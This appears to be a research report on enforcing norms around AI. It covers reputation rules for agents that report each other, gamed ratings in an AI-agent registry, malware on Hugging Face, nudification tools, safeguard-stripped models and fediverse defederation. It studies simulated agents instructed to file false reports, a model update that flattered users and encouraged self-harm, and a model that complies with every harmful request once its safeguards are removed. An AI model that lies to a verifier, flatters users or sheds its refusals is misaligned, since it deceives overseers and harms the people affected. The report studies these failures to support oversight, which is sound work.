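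Backfire adds a penalty for false reports by excluding any agent whose report the verifier rejects. This deters lying, but it also excludes an honest agent that makes one mistake.

RepVote keeps score instead. An agent that has filed v valid and f false reports has a reliability of

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

With α = 2 and β = 1, a new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3, as if it had filed two valid reports and one false one. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a running total against the target. Once the total reaches 2/3, the verifier examines the target, everyone who contributed gets credit or blame, and the total returns to zero. A single report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, while an agent with a poor record must report the target repeatedly or have others report it too.

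An agent can cheat RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones. One remedy is to count each false report k times, which puts kf in place of f. EscRepVote goes further and makes each false report cost more than the one before, k for the first, 2k for the second and so on:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k × f(f + 1)/2)

The table follows a reporter who lies exactly half the time, with k = 3.

| Reports so far | RepVote | False reports count three times | EscRepVote |
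|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 valid, 3 false | 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/15 = 0.33 | 5/24 = 0.21 |
| 30 valid, 30 false | 32/63 = 0.51 | 32/123 = 0.26 | 32/1428 = 0.02 |

After 60 reports, this agent can still trigger a check under RepVote by reporting the same target twice, but under EscRepVote it would need to report the target 30 times. A careful liar that never lets its reliability drop below 2/3 can make 100 false reports out of 300 under RepVote, 42 if false reports count three times, and only 9 under EscRepVote.

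To compare the five rules, the researchers tracked the shares of violators and compliant agents that each rule had removed over the rounds. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. Bold marks the best rule in each row.

| Setting | Bad actors | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Trained | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
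| Marketing | Told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots | Trained | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots | Told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots | Hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
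| Chatbots | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Trained | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing | Hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

No rule was best in all 12 cases. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of them and never did badly. Backfire came first outright in five cases, compared with four for EscRepVote, and did especially well when bad actors filed false reports constantly, since each false report could get the bad actor who filed it removed. But Backfire also had the worst result in the table, 0.72, which is worse than chance. Someone who doesn't know what sort of bad actor to expect would do better with EscRepVote.

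Differences of a few tenths probably mean little. EscRepVote scored 2.76 against the trained marketing agents in the table, which used eight runs per case, but 3.40 in a separate test with four runs per case.

Checks cost computing time. Here is how much text the verifier had to process under each rule, with Checked as 1.

| Rule | Lowest cost | Highest cost | Cases cheaper than Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
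| Backfire | 0.14 | 1.97 | 9 of 12 |
| RepVote | 0.64 | 1.85 | 5 of 12 |
| EscRepVote | 0.63 | 1.71 | 8 of 12 |

EscRepVote was more accurate than Checked in 10 of the 12 cases and usually cheaper, because the verifier could ignore reports from known liars.

It is less clear how much of this would carry over to a real network. The agents in the simulation had fixed identities, so an agent that lost its place or its credibility couldn't return under a new one. On an open network, a liar whose reliability had sunk to 0.02 could open a new account and start again at 0.67. EscRepVote would make that more tempting than RepVote would, because it leaves liars with less to lose by starting over.

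All the rules except Naive also need a verifier whose verdict is final. A company that owns a platform can supply one, but the fediverse has thousands of servers and no verifier they all accept. Even where a verifier exists, an attacker might learn to fool it, which the study didn't test.

The escalating penalty also never fades, a problem that 15 rounds are too short to reveal. After 1,000 reports, an honest reporter who is wrong 5% of the time would have a reliability of 0.95 under RepVote but 0.20 under EscRepVote. A network intended to run for years would need some way for old mistakes to expire.

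### Ratings for AI agents

A public reputation system for AI agents already exists, and it has no central verifier. ERC-8004 is a standard for registries on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. An agent looking for another to do a job, such as analysing data, can look up strangers and see how earlier clients rated them. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or operators can rate it.

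Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
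| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers who look like part of a coordinated group | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of lifting an agent's score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

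The rule against rating your own agent stops almost nobody, because an owner can put a little money in a new wallet and rate from there. Scores are also easy to move, because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average that accepts enormous positive or negative numbers. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would only partly fix this. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to reach 90, and the typical agent in the data needed just one.

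The registry lets users record almost any number as a rating, so an agent's average can mix scores out of 5, scores out of 100 and monthly revenue in dollars.

Xiong and colleagues identified coordinated reviewers by tracing which wallet had first sent money to each reviewer's wallet and grouping reviewers who shared a source. A company that sets up wallets for its customers could leave the same trace, so a shared source is a reason for suspicion but not proof of coordination. The study also doesn't establish that anyone lost money by trusting a false score. But its findings on the near-total lack of evidence behind the ratings and the cost of adding a rating don't depend on this method.

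The standard does warn against averaging everyone's ratings, and it relies on other services to filter out unreliable reviewers. When the researchers looked, the reviewer-reputation systems needed for this didn't exist yet. The closest thing to a review step is that reviewers can withdraw their own ratings, but this depends on the reviewer choosing to do so. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers 980 ratings, none of which had been withdrawn.

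Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry use a median or trimmed average, limit the weight of any one reviewer or funding source, and ask for proof that the reviewer paid for a service. A median is much harder to move than a plain average, because an attacker needs about as many ratings as everybody else put together. Proof of payment would raise the price of a fake rating less than it seems, because an owner who pays their own agent from a second wallet gets most of the money back.

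Another approach limits what fake accounts can achieve instead of trying to prevent them. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a network in which agents extend limited amounts of trust to agents they know. If honest agents trust a swindler with $10 in total, the swindler can't draw more than that from them, even by creating a thousand fake agents that all trust one another. The drawback is that honest newcomers can do little until somebody already in the network trusts them.

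### Likes and downloads on a model host

Sites that host AI models have a looser kind of reputation system, which shows how many people have liked or downloaded each model. Many users treat a popular file as a safe one. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a fake version of an OpenAI privacy tool on Hugging Face. The uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added instructions to run a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency from Windows computers (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

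The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending projects, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that look machine-made, either a first and last name with three digits or an adjective and a noun with four. HiddenLayer concluded that the numbers were almost certainly inflated, so nobody knows how many real people downloaded the malware.

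Some of the fake accounts also followed another uploader, and HiddenLayer found nearly identical malware in six of that uploader's projects. Hugging Face removed the fake privacy tool after HiddenLayer reported it.

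## What can still be enforced once a model's weights are public?

Deleting the fake privacy tool stopped new downloads from Hugging Face but did not remove the copies people already had. Open weights pose the same problem, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* illustrates with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update had made one of OpenAI's closed models flatter its users and encourage self-harm, so the company restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot take back gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights, which people download over 3 million times a month.

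Enforcement therefore has to happen before the weights go out, or later at a point where the user still needs somebody else's help.

### Who can refuse what

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces how AI video models reach the people who make sexual deepfakes with them. A developer trains a base model and uploads its weights to a model host. Other people download the model, adapt it and upload their own versions, which others may adapt again. Some versions are built into applications, such as websites that undress the person in a photograph. Users either visit one of these sites or download a model and run it on their own computers.

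| Stage | Rough scale | What they can refuse | What they can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Ten families of open video models with over 10,000 downloads a month | To publish the weights, or to train on pornography | Anything people do with the weights after release |
| Hosts | Mainly Civitai and Hugging Face | To list a file, or to hand it over without conditions | Use of existing copies, or uploads to other sites |
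| Modifiers | 446,000 LoRA files trained on Civitai in 2024, by its own count | To make or share a version | Someone else making the same thing |
| Applications | Dozens of undressing apps | To carry out a request | People running a model themselves |
| Users | 24 million visitors to 34 providers' sites in September 2023 | To make the image | |

A rule that ten developers and two hosts follow affects nearly everyone below them in the table, whereas a rule for users depends on persuading millions of people, most of whom nobody can identify.

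The supply is even more concentrated than the table suggests. Kamachee and colleagues searched for the ten families on Civitai and on a site that archives its files, and Alibaba's Wan family made up 62% of the hits for sexual models. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 8,203 videos from a 4chan board where people request fake nudes of real people, ran them through a commercial detector, and attributed 66.5% to Wan. Part of this is due to Wan's general popularity, since it also accounted for 91% of the non-sexual videos in the Civitai search.

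Many users also depend on someone else's hardware. Cui and colleagues note that one of the Wan models needs a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 8 for a common image model. People without such a card have to use an inference provider, a service that runs models on its own computers and sends back the results. Like the owner of a closed model, an inference provider can refuse a request or ban the user. A refused user can try another provider, so one strict provider achieves little unless others are strict too.

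### What developers can do before release

Stability AI released its image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a filter that blocked sexual images, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch it off. The model's training data came from the web and included a lot of pornography, and versions of the model became standard tools for making sexual deepfakes. For version 2.0, released that November, the company removed adult content from the training data.

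Kamachee and colleagues later found 37,075 sexual models on Civitai built on version 1 and only 186 built on version 2. That 199-fold gap greatly exaggerates the effect of filtering, because people largely ignored version 2 for every purpose. The study's ratios of sexual to non-sexual models, 0.49 for version 1 and 0.20 for version 2, imply about 76,000 non-sexual models built on the first and 930 on the second. The ratios are the fairer comparison, and they suggest that filtering reduced sexual use by more than half relative to other use.

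Some users said on Reddit that they had dropped version 2 because it couldn't make sexual images. A developer that filters its training data may therefore lose users to one that doesn't. Filtering can also fail. Alibaba said it had removed inappropriate content from Wan's training data but gave few details, and the model still became the leading tool for sexual video.

Developers have two other options before they publish:

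- They can train a finished model to lose an ability, which researchers call unlearning. One method held up against as many as 2,500 steps of further training on sexual images. But enough retraining can undo any safeguard, according to *Open Technical Problems*, so the most a developer can do is make this slow and expensive.
- They can release the model in stages. The developer first runs it on its own servers, watches how people misuse it, then lets them adapt it there, and publishes the weights only after fixing what went wrong.

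None of the ten video developers reported releasing their model in stages or testing whether people could retrain it to make sexual content, although adapted versions account for much of the misuse. The developers may have done more than they published. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten and got one brief reply.

### Do licences stop anyone?

A developer can publish a model's weights and still forbid some uses of them through a use-restricting licence, often called a responsible AI licence. The licence allows every use except those on a list, which may include making sexual images of people without their consent. On the main hosting platforms, a modified model inherits the original's licence, so the ban formally applies to later versions too.

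The developer usually can't detect a breach of the licence on a private computer or identify who committed it. The only penalty is a lawsuit, which the developer would have to bring. The woman in the picture usually can't enforce the licence because she was never a party to it.

Five of the ten video model families have licences that mention non-consensual intimate imagery. Kamachee and colleagues single out four families as disproportionately used for sexual content. Two of those four have such a clause, and so do three of the other six. The sample is too small to prove anything, but it shows no sign that the clauses change behaviour. The researchers call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" once the weights are open.

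There is very little record of enforcement. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who make and share image models, mostly as a hobby. These creators said they could in theory sue someone who misused their models, but they knew of no strong American case that a model's creator had brought. The existing lawsuits came mainly from people whose data had been used for training. One creator had found pornography that others had made with his model against his wishes. Another doubted he had the evidence to prove that a model was his.

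It is often unclear whose licence applies to a model, because creators commonly merge several, such as one that is good at lighting and another that produces sharp detail, and each of those may itself be a mixture. A licence is more likely to influence a company with a public name and a legal department, because it has something to lose by ignoring the licence.

### What model makers enforce among themselves

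The creators in these interviews paid more attention to one another than to the hosts' written policies. Seventeen of the 19 relied heavily on a community while building their models, and 14 of those relied mainly on a group on the chat service Discord. Creators complained that the hosts' guidelines were vague and hard to apply to their own work. Four said they put their community's rules first.

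Those rules are mostly about credit. Members must acknowledge each other's work, and someone who copies another member's model can lose membership. One creator said that for anyone serious about the craft, being flagged is "a big step that nobody is ready to take". These groups meet most of the conditions that made informal enforcement work among the ranchers of Shasta County. Many members are friends or colleagues who know each other by name. They deal with one another constantly and depend on the group for advice, testing and an audience.

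But the rules protect the community's own members. One creator said that his community did not strictly enforce bans on models for explicit, harmful images unless the harm reached someone in the group. A rancher whose cattle ate a neighbour's hay had harmed someone in his own community, but a woman whose face ends up in a model has usually never heard of the Discord group where its maker gets advice, and nobody there loses anything by ignoring her.

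All of the creators recognised that models of child abuse or of identifiable people could do harm, and 12 wanted hosts to ban seriously harmful models. Seven objected to strict rules for creators, partly because they couldn't vouch for the models they had built on or control what users did later. One said that audiences want offensive images and that creators supply them to get attention.

Nineteen interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. The researchers found some participants through other participants' private groups, which probably makes communities look more important than they are. People who make models for creating fake nudes of strangers are also unlikely to volunteer for an interview about responsibility.

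Kang and colleagues recommend that hosts give concrete examples of banned models, provide checklists, and involve creator communities in writing the rules. These steps could help careful creators, some of whom already test one another's models before release. One creator had about 50 people look for errors in his model. The steps would do less to influence a group whose members see nothing wrong with what they make.

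### An audit of Hugging Face

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. The company has more power to enforce this policy than a site that only stores files, because it also offers Spaces. These are small web applications, usually built by users, that let visitors try a model in their browser. There were 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026. Many run on the company's own computers, where it could in principle block a request.

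*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) is a three-part study of how much blocking actually happens. Both researchers work with AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology platforms.

They first collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative AI, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% had code that checked the output for explicit material, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. The audit covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a later letter from the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, so 3% is about 15. This method could miss some protections, such as filters in outside services that a Space sends requests to.

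They then asked each of the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces to make a clothed woman in a picture topless, using one short, undisguised request, and seven did. The woman was AI-generated, to avoid harming anyone.

Finally, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what people asked for. The Spaces did not advertise sexual uses. Visitors always got an error message, and the researchers never generated an image. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A second AI model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The study reports percentages, from which approximate counts can be calculated.

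| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| To undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Women were 95% of the people whom users wanted to undress or sexualise. The 53 requests about minors were about 4.9% of all requests. In a follow-up note, the same group put the share that targeted children at "up to 4.5%", without explaining the difference.

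Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because Spaces that openly advertise nudity would attract more such requests. But the figure might be too high, because someone who got an error message could reword the request, and each new wording would count separately. The researchers deliberately kept no information about users, so they can't tell how many people made the 1,081 requests. They also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. The test does show that an ordinary-looking editing tool on Hugging Face attracts people who want to undress someone in a picture, within days and without any promotion.

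### The response to the audit

AI Forensics published its findings on 28 July 2026. Two days later, Senator Margaret Hassan, the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. She asked what review a Space received before it went public, how many Spaces the company had removed, and how a person could report a tool that someone had used against them. She wanted answers by 20 August. The letter threatened no penalty, so it put pressure on the company mainly through publicity and the prospect of legislation.

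In France, the high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service that receives reports of illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

Hassan's letter also cites a *WIRED* report in which Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem. The company added that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

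AI Forensics answered with a working detector. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, describe a system that tests a Space from outside, the way a user would:

1. It sends the Space a picture of a person and asks for an undressed version.
2. It checks whether the result is sexual.
3. It compares the face in the result with the face in the original. If the two match closely enough, the Space can undress a real person.

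The third step is needed because Hugging Face's policy doesn't ban all sexual images. An explicit picture of someone who doesn't exist can be acceptable, so a simple nudity filter would flag some images that the policy allows.

The detector works only on Spaces it can operate automatically. Of the 55 image-editing Spaces that were trending at the time, 83% (about 46) used a common software framework that usually allows this. The detector found several Spaces that could undress people in pictures. Bouchaud and Faddoul don't report how many it missed or wrongly flagged. They acknowledge that it can overlook a sexualised picture in which the person stays dressed, and that it can't detect a tool that produces a celebrity's face from a name alone.

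Hugging Face and its critics may both be right, because they are talking about different kinds of checks. Checking every request on 1.5 million Spaces written by strangers would be hard. It is much easier to test popular image editors periodically and suspend those that fail, and a small non-profit built a prototype of such a test within days of publishing its audit. The test could detect violations and help judge them, and Hugging Face would still impose the penalty and hear appeals.

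An EU ban on "nudification" tools was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, and Euronews' *L'UE interdit les outils de « nudification »* (2026) called it a first step. Bouchaud and Semenzin say the ban covers AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this, and that it targets the companies that develop such systems and the people who use them. A host that runs a Space written by somebody else doesn't clearly belong to either group.

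### Should hosts carry models without safeguards?

Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. People who have the weights can remove this training, and many then share the result. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

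Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October it took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader's other models without safeguards stayed up, including one built on the same base model, and so did several models that other uploaders openly promoted for attacks. The company did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only that one.

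If Hugging Face relies on an uploader's description of a model, the uploader can get around the rule by changing the description. Some of the remaining models are gated, so users must accept conditions before downloading the files. Gating can tie a download to an account, but accounts are easy to create.

People who want hosts to remove these models argue mainly that hosting makes them available to many more people. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but he sees giving everybody the finished product as a different matter. The models are also becoming more capable. In September, Anthropic tested a recent open-weight model and found that it exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, with its safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request.

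The developer of a tool that removes safeguards defended the practice to Stokel-Walker, saying that it turns a model into "an answering machine" and implies nothing about what people will ask it. Published weights also let independent researchers study advanced models without a company's permission. Security is particularly difficult because the skills for attacking a system overlap heavily with those for defending it. Even Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how safeguard removal works, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

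The disagreement is largely about how many people would do harm with a ready-made model but wouldn't or couldn't make one themselves, which nobody in this debate has measured. If the number is small, removal mostly inconveniences researchers and hobbyists. But a single serious attack by someone who needed the ready-made version could outweigh a lot of inconvenience, and that risk grows as the models improve. The case for removing models that uploaders advertise for attacks is much easier to make, since Hugging Face's policy already forbids them.

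### Do removed models come back?

After Civitai banned models of real people, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The models broke Hugging Face's rules too, but Kamachee and colleagues report that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

Cui and colleagues followed links that people on the 4chan board shared between late January and early March 2026. The links led to 1,451 models that their makers described as sexual, and 98.7% of these came through one public archive for models that other sites had taken down. Nearly all of the archive's models in the sample had started out on Hugging Face or Civitai. The original host had deleted 63.0% of them at least once, but all were still available for download.

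The 63% figure shows that a determined user can get around a deletion, but it doesn't measure what share of all deleted models survive. The researchers sampled an archive that exists to preserve deleted models, so models that disappeared for good could not be counted.

Deletion may still stop less determined users. Kamachee and colleagues compare deepfakes with pirated films and music, and cite research in which removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. Pirated copies remained available to anyone who kept looking, but some people didn't bother. The comparison is imperfect because there is no legal version of a fake nude of a classmate to buy instead. But many people who make these images are teenagers acting on impulse, and an extra hour of searching may put some of them off.

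Deleting models also offers limited protection to people like Antonia and Skye. Cui and colleagues found that about 56% of the fake sexual images and videos on the board showed people who were not celebrities, yet almost all of the models built to depict one person were of famous women. Users no longer need such a model to depict anyone else, because they can give a single photograph to a general-purpose image or video model and ask for the result they want. Deleting every model of a named person would therefore not stop the usual way of targeting an ordinary woman. Refusals by the developers of general models, and by the services that run them, matter more in her case.

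### Proposals for models that run at home

Most proposals focus on acting before a model reaches a private computer. Cui and colleagues want hosts to put more effort into stopping harmful models before publication than into deleting them afterwards. A host could test each upload automatically, much as AI Forensics tests Spaces, and hold any that fail for human review. An uploader who thought the result was wrong could appeal before any copies circulated. This screening would delay everyone else's uploads too, on a site with 2.9 million models and new ones constantly arriving.

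Other proposals aim to make misuse traceable. *Open Technical Problems* calls for better ways to trace where a model came from and how it has spread. Several creators interviewed by Kang and colleagues suggested a shared database of who made each model and how an image was produced, which would help them find people who misuse their work. Others wanted governments, AI companies, hosts and creators to agree on one standard licence, so that the rules would be the same on every site.

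Traceability would help with identification, the step that fails most often once a model is on a private machine. But it works only if labels stay attached, and a person planning to make fake nudes has good reason to remove them. Labels also have a drawback for honest creators. One interviewee worried that they would expose information about the people and private groups behind a model.

### What Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could change

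In September 2026, Nvidia, the largest company in AI hardware, agreed to buy Hugging Face, the most important host, for $12.9 billion. Nvidia expects to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

Nvidia's announcement contains little about enforcement. Among other things, the company promised to keep Hugging Face open to models from every developer and said its engineers could help improve safety. It did not mention content moderation, non-consensual images or models without safeguards.

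Nvidia would have more money for moderation than Hugging Face has now. It would also have more to lose from a scandal, because it sells to governments and large companies that care about its reputation, so it should respond more readily to pressure like Senator Hassan's. But Nvidia also profits when people run more AI models, and it has publicly argued for open weights, so it has reasons to keep restrictions light.

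A host that can shut harmful models out of the market can also shut out a competitor's models. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, Stan reports, citing Reuters. If Nvidia tightened the rules, developers whose models it removed would want some assurance that the reason was safety. Hugging Face gave them little reason for confidence in October, when it took down one hacking model and left similar ones up without explaining why.

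## How do fediverse servers sanction one another, and does it work?

Nobody can delete a file for everyone on the fediverse, as Hugging Face can for everyone who visits its site. The fediverse grew from about 6,000 servers in early 2022 to more than 29,000 in the summer of 2024, according to *Findings Report* (Kissane and Kazemi, 2024). The report draws on interviews with people who run medium-sized servers, and it found that some of their most stressful decisions concern other people's servers, which they can't directly control.

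### Why only the home server can punish a user

Suppose a user of a server called Birch posts AI-made nude images of a woman whose account is on another server, Maple. The user's address ends in Birch's name, so everyone can see which server the account is on, even if nobody knows who the user is. Birch, the account's home server, sends a copy of each post to the servers where people follow that account.

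Maple's administrators can delete their own copy, but only Birch's can remove the original, warn the user or close the account. Kissane and Kazemi point out that the user never agreed to Maple's rules and may not know them. The only way Maple can use the software to put pressure on Birch is by threatening to limit or end contact.

### From a report to a full block

Maple's administrators have several options, from mild to severe:

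1. Report the post. The report goes to Birch's moderators, who may delete the images and close the account. If they do, the problem is solved at its source.
2. Write to Birch's administrator. One moderator told Kissane and Kazemi that when several users of the same server cause trouble, the moderator first asks its administrator what is going on.
3. Block the account. Maple can shut out one user of Birch and leave everyone else's connections alone.
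4. Reject media. Maple stops accepting pictures and other files from Birch, but text still arrives.
5. Silence the server, which administrators also call limiting. Birch's posts disappear from Maple's public timelines, but Maple's members can still find and follow accounts there.
6. Suspend the server. This is defederation. No posts or messages pass between the two, and Mastodon deletes the follower links between their members, so lifting a mistaken block doesn't by itself bring those links back.

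The last three come from *Example Federation Policies*, a set of templates from IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators. Under one template, a server that keeps sending explicit images without the required labels has its media rejected. A server that often fails to moderate its members may be silenced, and one that knowingly allows illegal content faces suspension.

Like the durable fishing and irrigation groups that Ostrom studied, many administrators begin with a light penalty. They also give the other side time to respond. Before IFTAS lists a server as abandoned, for example, it reports the spam accounts there and waits seven days, messages the administrator and waits another seven, and then tries email. Administrators skip these steps when a server obviously exists for spam or harassment.

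Servers with different but defensible rules are harder to deal with. An administrator of one server told Kissane and Kazemi that communities should be free to have different norms, and that the team preferred to deal with individual conflicts. A founder of another server was enthusiastic about defederating quickly. Both were describing their own judgment, because few servers publish rules for when they will block another.

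Servers often keep their blocks private. Zhang and colleagues checked 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users and found that 364, or 20.1%, published their blocklists. Only 169 of those gave any reasons. The most common were spam (70% of the 169), harassment (50%) and automated accounts (47%), while 34% mentioned child abuse. AI was not among the ten most common categories, though an AI-made image could fall under several of them. An administrator whose server is blocked may therefore have to guess what to fix to get the block lifted.

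Defederation is also a weaker threat against a large server. Two of the 12 people Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to block mastodon.social, one of the network's largest servers, because they thought its moderation was poor, but doing so would have cut their own members off from a huge number of people. If Maple blocks Birch, Maple's members lose little when Birch has 50 users, but they may lose more than Birch's members do when Birch has hundreds of thousands.

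### What happens after a block

In *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024) tested whether defederation changes how people behave. They checked servers' public blocklists daily for new blocks and collected about 104 million public posts from 2021 and 2022. In their introduction, they report 214 defederation events, involving 275 servers and 661 accounts that had communicated between the servers before the blocks.

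The main analysis covers 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on blocking servers, all of which had recently replied to someone on the other side of the block. The researchers matched each one with a control account that had not gone through a defederation but was similar in how much it posted, how often it replied to people on other servers, how many servers it interacted with and how large its home server was.

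They then used difference-in-differences. Posting rises and falls for many reasons, so this method subtracts the change among the control accounts from the change among the affected accounts. The result estimates the block's effect, as long as the two groups would have followed the same trend without it.

| | On blocked servers | Their controls | On blocking servers | Their controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
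| Median posts in the week before | 18.5 | 20.5 | 17 | 15 |
| Median posts in the week after | 13 | 20.5 | 13 | 13 |
| Median change in total posts, three months before to three months after | −135.5 (21.9%) | −18 (9.5%) | −54.5 (10.7%) | −53.5 (11.1%) |

In the first week, the median for accounts on blocked servers fell by 5.5 posts, while their controls' median didn't change. On blocking servers, the difference from controls was only 2 posts, because the controls also slowed down. In a fuller statistical model of all the weeks, the estimated effect of being on a blocked server was a 21.4% drop in posting. The uncertainty range that Colglazier and colleagues report works out to a drop of between 11% and 31%.

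The researchers found no measurable effect on blocking servers and concluded that administrators can defederate without making their own members less active. However, the model's best estimate for those servers is a drop in activity of about 8%, with a range from a 22% drop to a 7% rise. The drop is probably smaller than on blocked servers, but with 150 accounts the study can't show that it is zero.

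The researchers measured behaviour by scoring posts with Perspective, an automated tool that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Compared with the controls, the median score on blocked servers fell by 0.005, which is tiny and could easily be chance. On blocking servers it didn't change.

So defederation seems to isolate people without reforming them. One likely reason is that users of a blocked server usually aren't told about the block or the reason for it, so they can't learn from it. The study also selected accounts because they had replied to someone on the other server, not because they had broken rules, so many of their owners may have done nothing wrong.

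Isolation may be enough for most of Maple's members, since the images stop arriving. It does much less for the woman depicted, because Birch's users can keep making the images and sharing them with one another and with any server that still accepts their posts.

Three features of the study limit what it can say about AI norms:

- The posts end in May 2022, three months before the release of Stable Diffusion, and the toxicity scores cover text and not images.
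- The researchers couldn't tell whether people who posted less had lost interest or had moved to another server.
- They excluded accounts that went through defederations on more than one day. The results therefore describe an isolated block or a single day's blocks, and a server that hundreds of others cut off over several months would probably lose far more of its activity.

### How people build a shared blocklist

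Blocking servers one at a time is slow, and new ones are easy to set up. An interviewee told Gehl, a researcher who also runs fediverse servers, that someone can buy a domain name, set up a server and be shouting racist abuse at people within 20 minutes. An expelled troll can return on a new server, much like someone using the cheap pseudonyms described in the section on reputation.

Administrators respond by sharing what they know about other servers. Two users, Marcia X and Ginger, created the hashtag #FediBlock for public warnings, and several people and groups now publish blocklists that others can import. Zhang and colleagues compared five of these lists.

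| List | How a server gets on it |
|---|---|
| Garden Fence | One server, sunny.garden, and others that the curator doesn't name have blocked it, and the curator has reviewed it by hand |
| Seirdy Tier-0 | At least 15 of 27 source servers block it, though the curator can overrule them |
| FediNuke | It is among the most severe cases on Tier-0 |
| IFTAS Do Not Interact | Human reviewers judge that it poses a serious risk, and label the type of harm |
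| IFTAS CARIAD | At least 51% of the services that IFTAS observes block it, and IFTAS approves the entry |

The blocklist curators combine three methods: reviewing servers by hand, ranking them by the severity of the harm, and counting how many other servers block them. Hand review can consider context, but it is slow and depends on the reviewer. A list based on severity blocks fewer harmless servers but misses more moderately bad ones. Counting blocks takes less work and doesn't depend on one person's opinion, but it only works if the other servers have good reasons for their blocks.

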